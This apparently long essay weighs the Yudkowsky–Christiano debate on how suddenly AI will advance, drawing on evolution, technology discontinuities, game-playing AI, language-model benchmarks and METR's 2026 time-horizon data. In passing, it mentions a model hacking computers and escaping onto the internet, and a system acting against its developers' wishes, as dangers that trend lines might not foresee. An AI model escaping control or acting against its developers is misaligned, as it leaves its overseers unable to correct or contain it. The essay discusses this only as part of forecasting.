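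Language models learn from human writing, so they start with knowledge that early humans had to build up. This removes one reason to expect a jump. Others may remain, because AI systems can copy themselves and so share what they learn far faster than people can. If they began to accumulate knowledge without human help, that could be a second threshold, and human evolution offers little evidence about how quickly they would cross it.

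Christiano guessed that humans were the species that took off because we were just smart enough to do it over a few hundred thousand years, about as long as evolution needed to improve our brains noticeably. A smarter descendant would have overtaken us if we had been slower, and we couldn't have been much faster because a less intelligent ancestor would then have taken off already. The same reasoning applied to AI gives his crossover point, when AI first matches the pace of human researchers.

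### Differences between people

Yudkowsky also argued that gradualism predicts too little variation between individual people. He said that Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple with 90% of his taste in design and could not find one, despite having almost unlimited money to offer. Another successful founder told Yudkowsky he would gladly pay $100 million for somebody who could do 80% of what the founder did. Yudkowsky had also underestimated this variation. He spent years writing a long series of essays because he believed that many young people must have abilities close to his and need only some concentrated hints. He thought the effort had largely failed.

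He proposed a "Sparse World Hypothesis" to explain this. A person becomes exceptional only by passing several thresholds at once, after which their skills begin to compound. Very few people therefore come close to the best, even among eight billion with nearly identical brains. He expected far fewer AGI projects than people, with designs that differ more than brains do, so if Jobs had no near-equal, he saw little reason to expect the leading AI project to have one.

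The evidence for the main example is thin. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of what Nick Beckstead had told him. Ngo added that Apple's share price looked very healthy. Christiano did not see why his view should make any prediction about Jobs. He expected technologies to improve as they had in the past, and people to vary as much as they always had.

Christiano is right that the gap between the best person and the next best at one moment is different from takeoff speed, which concerns how one technology changes over time. Apple could not make a slightly worse copy of Jobs, but an AI company can train a slightly smaller model, and its rivals can hire its engineers. The argument does show that small differences between minds can lead to large differences in what they achieve. Even that is awkward for Yudkowsky, because a wide range of human ability means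 a steadily improving AI would take longer to get from the level of an ordinary worker to that of the best one.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, revived the case for a sudden takeoff in an essay called "Foom & Doom". His evidence is that the human cortex, which once learned to hunt and gather, later learned quantum mechanics without any redesign. He infers that a fairly simple learning method can master anything people can. He does not think that large language models use this method or that they will grow into superintelligence. He expects some future approach to use it and reach superintelligence with very little computing power, and guesses that getting there from the first impressive results would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety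 disagree with him and see a smooth path from language models to superintelligence.

Byrnes's version has an advantage over Yudkowsky's because it does not depend on how quickly evolution moved. However, it assumes that early brain-like systems would be nearly useless. He argues that a system that cannot imitate human writing has to work everything out for itself, and that by the time it can do that at all, it is close to superhuman. Animals are a problem for this claim, because a dog learns with a brain and falls far short of a person, yet a system as capable as a dog would be very valuable for controlling a robot.

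One commenter who expected a more gradual takeoff gave about a 3% chance to the extreme version, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The commenter did not think events had refuted Byrnes, but counted the enormous investment in AI as about 2-to-1 evidence against him. The commenter also thought there was about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress would happen before AI could fully automate AI research.

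This commenter also used the brain to estimate how fast AI might pass through the human range. Making a human brain ten times larger might raise IQ by about four standard deviations, while ten times more effective computing power seemed to improve language models by about one standard deviation. If AI began to gain as much from scale as brains might, it could pass through the human range in months, or possibly weeks. Another commenter agreed that a new approach would probably bring a faster takeoff than language models would, but expected that its memory and ability to keep learning would work badly at first.

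### What one case can establish

Human evolution proves that general intelligence is possible and that natural selection could produce it from an ape in a few million years. This is strong evidence against the view that competence must always come one domain at a time. It also makes it reasonable to take seriously the idea that AI could take over the world, since, as Bensinger pointed out, general intelligence has already done so once.

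The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is much weaker evidence about speed. There is only one case, and both sides can explain it. Only a successful species can ask the question, so we would find a success in our past however unlikely it had been. AI has also already taken a different route. Yudkowsky described chimpanzees as nearly useless because they are not general, but language models became useful to very many people while they still lacked some abilities that every adult has, as Christiano had predicted in his reply. This makes a repeat of the human pattern less likely, but it does not rule out a core of generality that nobody has found yet.

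Yudkowsky does not trust the analogy in every respect either. When people tell him that AI may turn out kind because evolution made humans fairly kind, he rejects the argument because AI will come from a different process. He may be right to apply the suddenness to AI and not the kindness, but the comparison between chimpanzees and humans cannot justify that choice without a theory of how minds work.

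## The evidence from earlier technologies

Human evolution is a single case, but there are thousands of technologies, and Christiano expected AI to develop as most of them had. On September 21 he said AI would resemble things like early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He said Yudkowsky was predicting that AI would be like nuclear weapons. He added that Yudkowsky probably thought the history of technology pointed to a sudden takeoff and that gradualists were choosing something odd to extrapolate.

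### Innovation or industry

Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether AGI is more like an innovation or like a performance measure for a whole industry, and Christiano accepted this. In an innovation, somebody builds a prototype that does something nothing before it could. In an industry, thousands of people make small improvements under heavy investment, and overall performance rises fairly steadily. Christiano later gave a rough test, under which a gain counts as an innovation if finding it took little work compared with all the work already done on the problem.

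He thought innovations rarely have big effects at first, because they start small and turn into industries as they grow. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already looked to him like a typical industry. Shulman gave a statistical reason to expect steady progress in such a field. When thousands or millions of people contribute, one group's lucky find makes little difference to the total.

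Yudkowsky replied that a large field can spend billions without anyone trying the approach that works. He thought AlphaGo had shown this, since companies had long invested in better software without assembling a team like DeepMind's to work on Go.

### The Wright Flyer, the atomic bomb and Bitcoin

On December 17, 1903, Orville Wright flew a powered airplane for 12 seconds over a beach near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Yudkowsky argued that earlier powered machines had not flown at all, rather than flying 80% slower. He also thought nobody could have predicted the flight by studying the travel industry of the time. The Wrights spent about $1,000 on their experiments. Their best-known American rival, Samuel Langley, had $50,000 from the War Department, and his machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before they succeeded.

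Christiano answered that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was an industry. Few people had worked on flight before 1903, partly because the first airplane would be worth so little. The first scheduled passenger airline did not open until 1914. Cotra, explaining Christiano's view, distinguished measures that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, from measures that hardly anyone is trying to improve, such as the height a machine can fly. Kitty Hawk was a jump only in the second kind. She said that on Christiano's view, AI's Kitty Hawk had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. The field was now in the long period of improvement that came after. Yudkowsky thought Kitty Hawk corresponded to the arrival of AGI, which was still to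 come.

The Flyer also had closer predecessors than Yudkowsky's description suggests. In 1902 the Wrights glided more than 600 feet, about five times as far as the first powered flight. They had already solved most of the problem of control, and the engine completed a working system. But the case shows that two people with little money can beat a better-funded project if the whole field is small.

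The atomic bomb is a harder case for Christiano, who called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible. The first one tested worked at full power in July 1945, and another destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. But he pointed out that the bomb took years to develop and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money. He also thought it no coincidence that the country that built it was spending so much on weapons, about 35% of the world total by his corrected estimate. He said the Manhattan Project was only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The share was if anything lower, since the project cost about $2 billion at the time and the US made roughly $180 billion worth of munitions during the war. The B-29, the bomber that carried the weapon, cost more to develop and build than the project did.

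Christiano thought that with a few more years and another few tens of billions of dollars, nuclear weapons would have become a significant improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar, though not an absurdly large one. Yudkowsky sarcastically asked whether he would like to dismiss the bomb altogether, since it arguably had not changed who won the war, enough conventional bombing could do similar damage, and somebody could surely find a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual. The underlying objection is good, because anyone who can choose the measure after the event can make almost any history look smooth. Governments do care about destruction or deterrence per dollar, so it is not an arbitrary measure, but they also cared that one aircraft could now destroy a city, and by that measure the change was abrupt.

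Yudkowsky argued that Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central operator, had no close precursor. He said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier that contained 95% of the ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He added that a slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency that the US authorities had shut down, would have been useless, so Bitcoin's inventor had to find something regulators could not easily stop. Christiano's only direct answer was that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021.

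A better one follows from his general argument. Bitcoin did work without a weaker version being in use first, although its designer drew on published proposals from the 1990s. But its effects grew slowly. It started in January 2009 and had no market price for most of that year, and in May 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. The total value of all bitcoins didn't reach a trillion dollars until 2021. Twelve years is quick for a new kind of money, but it gave governments and investors plenty of time to notice.

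### AI Impacts' search for sudden advances

Each side could go on producing examples, so a systematic count would be more useful. AI Impacts had attempted one in a study led by Katja Grace, which it expanded in 2020. The researchers examined 38 technological trends. They fitted a line or curve to the earlier record of each one and measured how far a new advance stood above it, in years of progress at the previous rate. They called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if they judged the data good enough to trust. Ten events met both conditions:

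| Event | Date | Measure that jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of messages across the Atlantic |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic |
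| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram |
| First intercontinental missiles | 1958 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic |
| A new ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction |

The size of a jump, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. Suppose a record rises from 10 to 20 over a century and then suddenly reaches 35. If progress was linear, at 0.1 a year, the jump is worth 150 years and counts as large by AI Impacts' threshold. If it was exponential, doubling every century, the jump is worth only 81 years and falls below the threshold. Slow trends also make large jumps easier. When a record has barely moved for centuries, one ambitious builder can put it hundreds of years ahead. AI moves so fast that even a jump worth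 five years could be decisive, though it would fall far below the threshold.

Several of the ten were not very useful. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells about 40 km into the air but did little for the war effort. The *Great Eastern* failed as a passenger ship. Grace distinguished features of a technology, such as altitude or size, from measures closer to its full value. Most of the discontinuities were in features. The clearest example is the atomic bomb, which AI Impacts estimated was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram, though it found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

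Other abrupt jumps came when a technology crossed a threshold. Airplanes had been faster than ships for years before one could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When one did, in 1919, the record crossing time fell abruptly, although airplanes had improved by ordinary steps. This pattern fits Yudkowsky's view, because AI might improve for years on separate tasks and then suddenly be able to do a whole job.

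The ten events fall within nine of the 38 trends, or about a quarter. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity, so this share can't be taken as the chance that a typical technology will jump. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on the logs, tried to avoid this bias by surveying technologies independently, and arrived at 24%. Shah replied that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for the possibility that his whole model was wrong.

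Timing is one reason for a lower estimate. If a trend that lasts 200 years has a 24% chance of containing one large jump, the chance of a jump in any particular decade is about 1%. Shulman similarly argued that AI could accelerate enormously by speeding up AI research, without any unusual discovery, so a discovery that caused an unprecedented jump at exactly that moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

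But he also pointed out that a technology is more likely to cross a given milestone during a jump, because jumps cover more ground. Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for a century and also gains 100 units in one sudden jump. That jump makes up half of the total rise, so a milestone placed at random has an even chance of falling inside it. The figure that matters for AGI is therefore the share of all progress that comes in jumps. AI Impacts did not measure this, and Shulman judged that most milestones still fall in ordinary periods.

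### Secrets and efficient investment

Yudkowsky's broadest criticism was of Christiano's assumptions about investors. The day after his commentary on the 2018 essay, he compared its picture of the world with the investor Peter Thiel's idea of secrets, which are important things that people could find out but few know. Thiel thinks innovation depends on people believing that such secrets exist. According to Yudkowsky, the essay requires that there be none on the way to AGI. Every profitable approach would already be well known and well funded, so nobody could spend $1 billion on computing for the crucial approach before somebody else had spent $100 million on it.

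He said he had written fiction about a world like that, where companies had vaccine factories ready before a pandemic because somebody had calculated the profit. Covid-19 had shown that the real world was different. He admitted that AGI might lie in the direction everybody was already pursuing, but he wanted to know how Christiano could be confident of this in advance.

Yudkowsky cited Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer, as evidence that even financial markets fail this standard. Share prices fell sharply on September 20, 2021, on fears that the company would default, but he had read about its troubles several weeks earlier. If traders with so much money at stake could react late, he saw no reason to trust companies to invest in early AI at the right time, since AI had far fewer competitors and higher barriers to entry. He said the same of the market's response to Covid-19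 and to the mortgage crisis. Christiano noted that the stock market was down only 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down by 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky replied that a movement of that size was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande.

But a sudden fall is weak evidence that investors reacted late. Suppose a share will be worth $100 if a company survives and $20 if it defaults, and traders correctly put the chance of default at 30%. The share should trade at $76. If the company then defaults, the price falls by almost three quarters, even though the traders made no mistake. Evergrande's shares had already lost most of their value that year. The example still counts against a simple version of gradualism, because even investors with perfect foresight cannot make events smooth. Christiano therefore needs his claim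 about how technology improves as well as his claim about where money goes.

When Bensinger asked him about secrets, he described two regularities. The stronger is that it takes a lot of work to make something valuable. The slightly weaker one is that more people work on a problem when the rewards are larger. He said either would help his case on its own. Large rewards attract people who use up the easy gains, so whoever comes next has to do much more to get ahead.

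Yudkowsky agreed that valuable things often take a lot of work, but thought Christiano also had to show that AGI would cost something like $100 billion, that several parties would spend $10 billion first, and that the first $10 billion would already bring large benefits. Yudkowsky thought the necessary work sometimes took 20 or 200 people, and that a core research team often stopped working well once it grew past about 50.

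His vaccine example is a good one, since early factories would have been worth far more to the world than they cost. But a company that built one could not know when a pandemic would come, and governments would probably have stopped it from charging what the vaccine was worth. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell a partly capable system at once. AI has since become a very heavily funded industry, which fits Christiano's expectation but does not show that every important idea is getting funded.

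Karnofsky raised another problem for believers in secrets. He did not see how he could give more than a 5% chance to a jump like the one Yudkowsky described without giving the same chance to every startup with a plausible plan to transform its industry. Thiel had made a great deal of money, but as far as Karnofsky knew, none of his investments in ambitious physical technology had come close to achieving its original vision.

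### Whether startups make large jumps

After MIRI published the logs, a commenter argued that Christiano's rule depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. Small startups sometimes succeed where large companies failed. If a startup built a transformative AI using a new technology, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI was crowded but that technology was not, so no outcome could disprove the rule.

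Christiano replied that he was happy to consider examples, but that startups making rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal looked rare to him and accounted for a very small share of all technological progress. He also said his rule applied to tasks people care a lot about, even broadly described ones such as making money. This partly answers the objection. If a group suddenly beats everyone at a valuable task, Christiano has to count it as a surprise, even if the group is tiny and its method was unknown.

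The commenter then suggested, as a compromise, that a new idea usually needs so much further work that its first version is only slightly better than what exists, but that improvement then proceeds at a different rate. Christiano thought the first version was usually worse. He said that in a small field nobody notices until the new technology overtakes the old one, but in a large field people start investing heavily before then. Observers can then see two continuous curves approaching each other and estimate when they will cross. He gave solar power, digital computers and early automobiles as examples. He thought AI was unlikely to look fairly different within 5 years, but reasonably likely to within 20.

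The commenter still objected that a dangerous AI might not need the long final stage of development. Most software has to be easy to use and work with other programs before anyone will buy it, and regulators may delay it further. A system acting against its developers' wishes could skip all of this, so the time from idea to effect could be shorter than for any product in the historical record. This seems right, but the system would still have to be very capable, and most of Christiano's argument is about how long it takes to build such a system.

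### Reference class tennis

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases to compare with the new one. In "reference class tennis", each side rejects the other's comparison and offers its own, and nobody has a rule for choosing between them. Yudkowsky objected that the 2018 essay ruled out every sudden case while assuming, without saying so, that competitive manufacturing was the right comparison. Christiano knew that his list of ordinary technologies felt like reference class tennis to Yudkowsky, but said he simply expected future progress in a field to resemble its past progress.

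Bensinger doubted that such comparisons were very informative. He imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a single bomb to destroy a city. The listener should estimate how powerful that bomb might be by thinking about physics, and mostly ignore the history of boats and buildings. Similarly, a customer already inside a bookshop should not worry that most shops don't sell books. Bensinger thought the rise of humans was better evidence about AGI than any number of examples like the steam engine.

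Shah answered with an analogy. If someone claims that a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton in her house, he argued, it is reasonable to start below 10% because few people own one, and to raise that estimate on learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween. Similarly, he would start at about 5% for a sudden jump in AI and go higher if AGI involved something comparable to new physics. He saw no sign of that, because the human brain did not seem to him different in kind from a neural network. Ngo added that history can be informative even if bombs and minds have nothing in common, since it shows how rare great leaps of insight are and how people tend to exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies.

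Shah's approach is better because it lets a forecaster use both kinds of evidence. It also traces the disagreement to whether general intelligence needs something that present AI systems lack. Yudkowsky would not have objected to focusing on AI, since he said he discussed bridges and bombs mainly to engage with Christiano on Christiano's terms and was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different".

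The amount invested does help to sort the cases. The Wright brothers and Bitcoin's inventor spent very little, and their inventions had little effect for years. The 1987 superconductor also came from small research groups, and its practical uses are still limited. The atomic bomb changed the world within weeks, but only after a government had spent $2 billion on it. None of these cases combines a small project with an immediate, overwhelming effect, so they count against Yudkowsky's scenario in which a small team with an odd prototype ends the world.

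These points count less against suddenness itself. Heavy investment in the Manhattan Project brought the bomb's date forward and made it likely that a rich country would build the bomb first. But it did not produce a bomb a tenth as powerful a year earlier, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, so physics did not allow a useful intermediate product.

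## The evidence from AI test scores

AI test scores are more direct evidence in this dispute than the histories of airplanes or bombs, because researchers have tested successive programs on the same tasks for decades. Christiano expected the scores to keep rising fairly steadily. Yudkowsky thought AI had already made some large jumps, and that no one could use smooth scores to predict when the important abilities would arrive.

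### Go and chess

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky saw this as a clear break in trend, and Astral Codex Ten also calls AlphaGo a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to measure it with Elo ratings.

The gap d between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected score of the higher-rated one, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a draw counts as half a win:

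| Program's rating compared with the champion's | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 600 points below | 3% |
| 400 below | 9% |
| 200 below | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 200 above | 76% |
| 400 above | 91% |
| 600 above | 97% |

A program that gains 200 points every year needs six years to get from the top of this table to the bottom, but half of the change comes in the middle two years. Someone who only counts wins against champions will see a sudden jump even when the rating rises steadily.

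Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. Christiano estimated that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later and stronger program, was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took about five, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years because DeepMind had used more computing power during play, and a little more because programs that play against versions of themselves tend to get inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. He had first said five or six, and he settled on about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He had also argued at first that beating the best human came only slightly early, and that most of the lead lay beyond that level. He now admitted that he had understated how much of the gap came from reaching Lee Sedol's level.

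Christiano had first measured progress in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Yudkowsky worried that somebody had tried different measures in hindsight until one made events look predictable, and he asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that he used "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph of the earlier trend dated from before AlphaGo. That answers the charge of hindsight, at least for the trend. Yudkowsky had a better point when he wondered whether Elo still measured the same thing far above human level. A gap of 3,200 points implies that the weaker program would score about one point in 100 million games, and nobody can play that many games to check. Christiano agreed that Elo was extremely problematic in that range.

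Christiano attributed the jump to how little anyone had invested before. One programmer had written most of Zen, a leading Go program, and DeepMind then put a large team and far more computing power on the problem. He expected such a jump whenever a company takes over from hobbyists, but not in a field where companies have already spent billions.

Chess offers a test of this explanation, because people had worked on it much harder. Chess programs had gained roughly 50 Elo points a year since the 1980s, with no large jump when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would steepen for Deep Blue, level off, and jump again for DeepMind's programs, though he said he had no strong opinion. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. That score of 64% corresponds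 to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of ordinary progress. Critics thought Stockfish had played under unfavorable settings, so the real lead may have been smaller.

The same method put DeepMind about ten years ahead in Go and at most about two in chess. Christiano's explanation predicts this difference, while a general tendency for AI to improve in jumps does not. The difference may also be because top chess programs draw most of their games and have less room left to improve. But even on Christiano's account, a single team moved a neglected field forward by a decade, so it matters a great deal whether the research that leads to AGI will be neglected.

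### EfficientZero

On November 3, 2021, Yudkowsky offered Christiano EfficientZero as a counterexample. This program, by a small academic team, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had used 20 billion frames, or 200 million in a more efficient version that replayed past frames, although MuZero also scored higher. Yudkowsky thought this result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for present-day AI. He regarded MuZero as the central model for anyone trying to build AGI, so he gave a sudden gain in that line of research more weight than one in a minor task.

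The paper reported average scores 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best. Yudkowsky said a ratio of scores meant little, and that it was better to ask how many frames the older program would have needed to do as well. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that the more efficient MuZero would have needed four times as many. Christiano accepted frames as the natural unit, but a fourfold gain did not amaze him given the gains of the two previous years. He said MuZero had perhaps been a twofold improvement on the best method of a year earlier, which had been a fourfold improvement on the one before.

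He also pointed out that MuZero had never been the best program at learning from so little play. A small university group held that record with a method called SPR, which learned to predict much more than MuZero about what would happen next in the game but was worse at planning ahead. EfficientZero combined the two methods, and he thought that combination alone would have beaten the record. Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, called one of EfficientZero's main ideas "super obvious" and remembered people discussing it around 2018. She wondered why DeepMind had not tried it.

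Yudkowsky thought this was the point, because if a company could fail to make an obvious improvement for years, the same could happen on the way to AGI. Ngo added that DeepMind seemed to care about Atari and about learning from less data. Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value and that DeepMind had probably not tried very hard. If it had tried as hard as the new team and failed, he would have given another group only a 10–20% chance of making such progress. He said a big, valuable application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be truly surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial for practical robots.

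Yudkowsky complained that this let Christiano excuse any awkward result. Christiano denied that he had to "defy or excuse" EfficientZero, since his view made such leaps less likely but not impossible. If he gave a leap like this a 10% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 30%, the leap would favor Yudkowsky by 3 to 1. But each ordinary result would favor Christiano by 90 to 70, so five of them would more than cancel the leap. One surprising paper cannot settle the dispute, and the two men had not agreed in advance on which papers to count. Two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had posted a graph that he thought slightly favored Christiano, and he now reasonably asked why that should count if EfficientZero did not.

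In the exchange, Christiano agreed that his view depended on transformative AI coming from mainstream research, with more work going into it than went into language models in 2021. That assumption has held so far. The leading AI systems of 2026 grew out of language models, and EfficientZero did not start a separate route to AGI.

### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

The sharpest argument about test scores came in the comments on the published log. Matthew Barnett, who wrote forecasting questions for the website Metaculus, posted a graph of how well language models predicted text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection that includes many *Wall Street Journal* articles. Researchers usually report this as perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 scored about 36 and GPT-3 about 20. Barnett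 saw a small break in the trend, worth one or two years of ordinary progress. He suggested that people had found GPT-3 so impressive because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he later took back the word "marketing".

Gwern replied that OpenAI had released the GPT-3 paper without even a tweet, and that its impact had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and nobody had predicted that from a graph of perplexity. Gwern described progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each new idea improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, so the overall line stays straight only as long as somebody finds the next idea. For example, Go programs based on older search methods had stopped improving, and DeepMind's new approach started another curve.

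Gwern then listed questions that no one could answer by extending the straight line. How low would the score have to go before a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet? What ability would appear next, and at what model size? How much money would another small improvement earn? As far as Gwern could tell, an honest believer in the line could only answer that it would continue.

A simple model shows how both men could be right about the same data. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, and AI acquires each one abruptly at a random moment during a ten-year period. It will gain about 100 skills a year, give or take ten, and a graph of the total will look almost straight. But the graph doesn't show which skill comes next, so if one of the 1,000 is dangerous, someone watching the graph will get no warning before AI acquires it.

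Yudkowsky took up Gwern's argument and asked whether gradualism was "sort of a shell game". He said that when AI abilities jump, gradualists point to some underlying measure that stayed smooth, but when the conversation turns to AGI, they promise that the abilities themselves will arrive smoothly. He cared about milestones, and compared forecasting from underlying measures to forecasting the Moon landing by extending a million-year trend in brain size.

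Christiano answered by offering to forecast revenue, jobs, any existing benchmark or anything else Yudkowsky named. For example, he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would come closer to doubling each year than to growing tenfold. He suspected that Yudkowsky had no quantitative predictions to compare with his. Yudkowsky admitted that he was mostly uncertain, and said this was part of why he found it hard to bet. He instead asked Christiano to predict milestones and headlines for the next five years.

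The offer is a good answer to the charge of switching measures, because somebody who names the measure in advance can't switch it later. It does less to answer Gwern's questions, since nobody had a series of past measurements for escaping onto the internet. Another commenter similarly pointed out that revenue from language models had been zero for years before it began to rise around the time of GPT-3, and that Barnett's graph did not show where that would happen. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some, and that what matters is whether the curve is smooth afterwards.

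Some evidence suggested that perplexity tracks things people care about. When Google tested its Meena chatbot in 2020, human judges rated whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation, and their ratings improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. The essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tried to supply the link that Gwern said was missing by fitting a curve relating GPT-3's accuracy on benchmarks to its text-prediction error. It then used published scaling laws, which relate that error to computing power, to forecast the performance of larger models. The essay assumed that OpenAI had trained its models on more text than was efficient. In 2022 DeepMind found nearly the opposite for the largest models, which shows how quickly the basis for such a forecast can change.

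Barnett also found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure and the jumpy ones were not. One reply gave arithmetic as a jumpy quantity that can be measured. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got only about half of such problems right. But part of such jumps comes from the scoring. Suppose a five-digit answer counts only if every digit is right. When accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 59%. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that many language model abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly improved gradually when scored with partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring is still sometimes right, as with attacks on banks or power stations, where an attempt that almost works still fails.

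The commenter who raised arithmetic also asked why gradualists had not predicted GPT-3's abilities. Such forecasts would have been extremely valuable to companies and safety researchers, so the most likely reason nobody made them is that nobody could. I think this is the strongest point on Gwern's side.

 It would have been a much weaker one if somebody had written down such forecasts in 2018 and been right.

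### Task length and capability indexes

Researchers have since built measures that come closer to what Yudkowsky asked for. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also done, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model it tested, released that February, had a horizon of about an hour.

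*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from February 2025 would have given three doublings by November 2026, to about eight hours, which is a fifth of a working week. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. Still, it shows that a series can rise without any obvious jump and far exceed a careful forecast in less than two years.

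The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less reliable. If the estimates of how long tasks take people were consistently off by as much as people's speeds usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour "week" could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

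The same multiple of task length can also represent a large or a small gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Below 30 minutes, a slight gain in ability could greatly increase a model's measured time horizon.

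The tasks also favor work that a computer can check. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on these. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

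Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late 2025 it estimated that the best models' scores had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, though without a sudden jump. Text-prediction error at OpenAI has also fallen faster since early 2026. Forecasters sometimes convert the index into estimates of how long a task AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could do in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam also found that the gap was growing. If so, benchmarks also overstate how fast AI is improving at real work.

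On balance, these measures fit Christiano's picture of the technology better than Yudkowsky's. Companies released models for years, and none was several years ahead of the trend. But Yudkowsky never predicted that such trends would break before the end, so the fact that they held is only weak evidence against him. The steepening also makes the trends less reassuring, because progress that doubles in speed every couple of years can be continuous and still leave very little time.

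### The 2026 surge in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of sudden results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, AI systems still had trouble with high school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems designed for top experts. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, sooner than Christiano had thought likely.

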